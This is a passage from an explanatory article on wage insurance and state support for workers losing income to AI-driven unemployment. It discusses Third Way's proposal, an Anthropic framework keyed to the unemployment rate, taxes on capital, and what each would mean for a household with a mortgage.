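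Wage insurance helps people who take a lower-paid job, which unemployment benefits don't. Third Way, a think tank, proposes temporary federal payments to replace part of the lost pay for older workers who have to accept lower wages. An earlier US program for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. On those terms, if the larger earner's pay fell from $6,000 to $3,500 a month, the couple would receive $1,250 a month for eight months before reaching the cap. The payments would restore their budget for a while, but would end long before the mortgage was paid off.

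Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that ties public support to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it favors wage insurance and universal investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. It cites US evidence that wage insurance pays for itself by getting people back to work sooner, along with less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and pay for basic needs once those benefits run out. For unemployment above historical peaks, the framework lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, without yet endorsing any of them. As an AI developer, Anthropic has an interest in such taxes, though it says it is willing to pay its fair share.

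Taxes like these matter because a state that relies on taxing wages loses revenue when wages fall. In the earlier example, where labor's share falls from 60% to 50%, an extra tax of one-fifth of capital income would raise enough to replace all the lost wages. This assumes owners of capital don't move their profits abroad or invest less. Investors in AI firms would then pay through the tax system for a loss that few private insurers could cover.

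Even a state that could afford this might not protect mortgages fully. In its most severe scenario, Anthropic proposes that benefits move toward a common floor, because paying people in proportion to their old salaries becomes hard to justify after several years. But lenders sized the mortgages to those salaries. If the floor were $2,000 a month, the couple would have $6,000 a month to cover $7,128 of debts and living costs, and they would probably have to sell the house.
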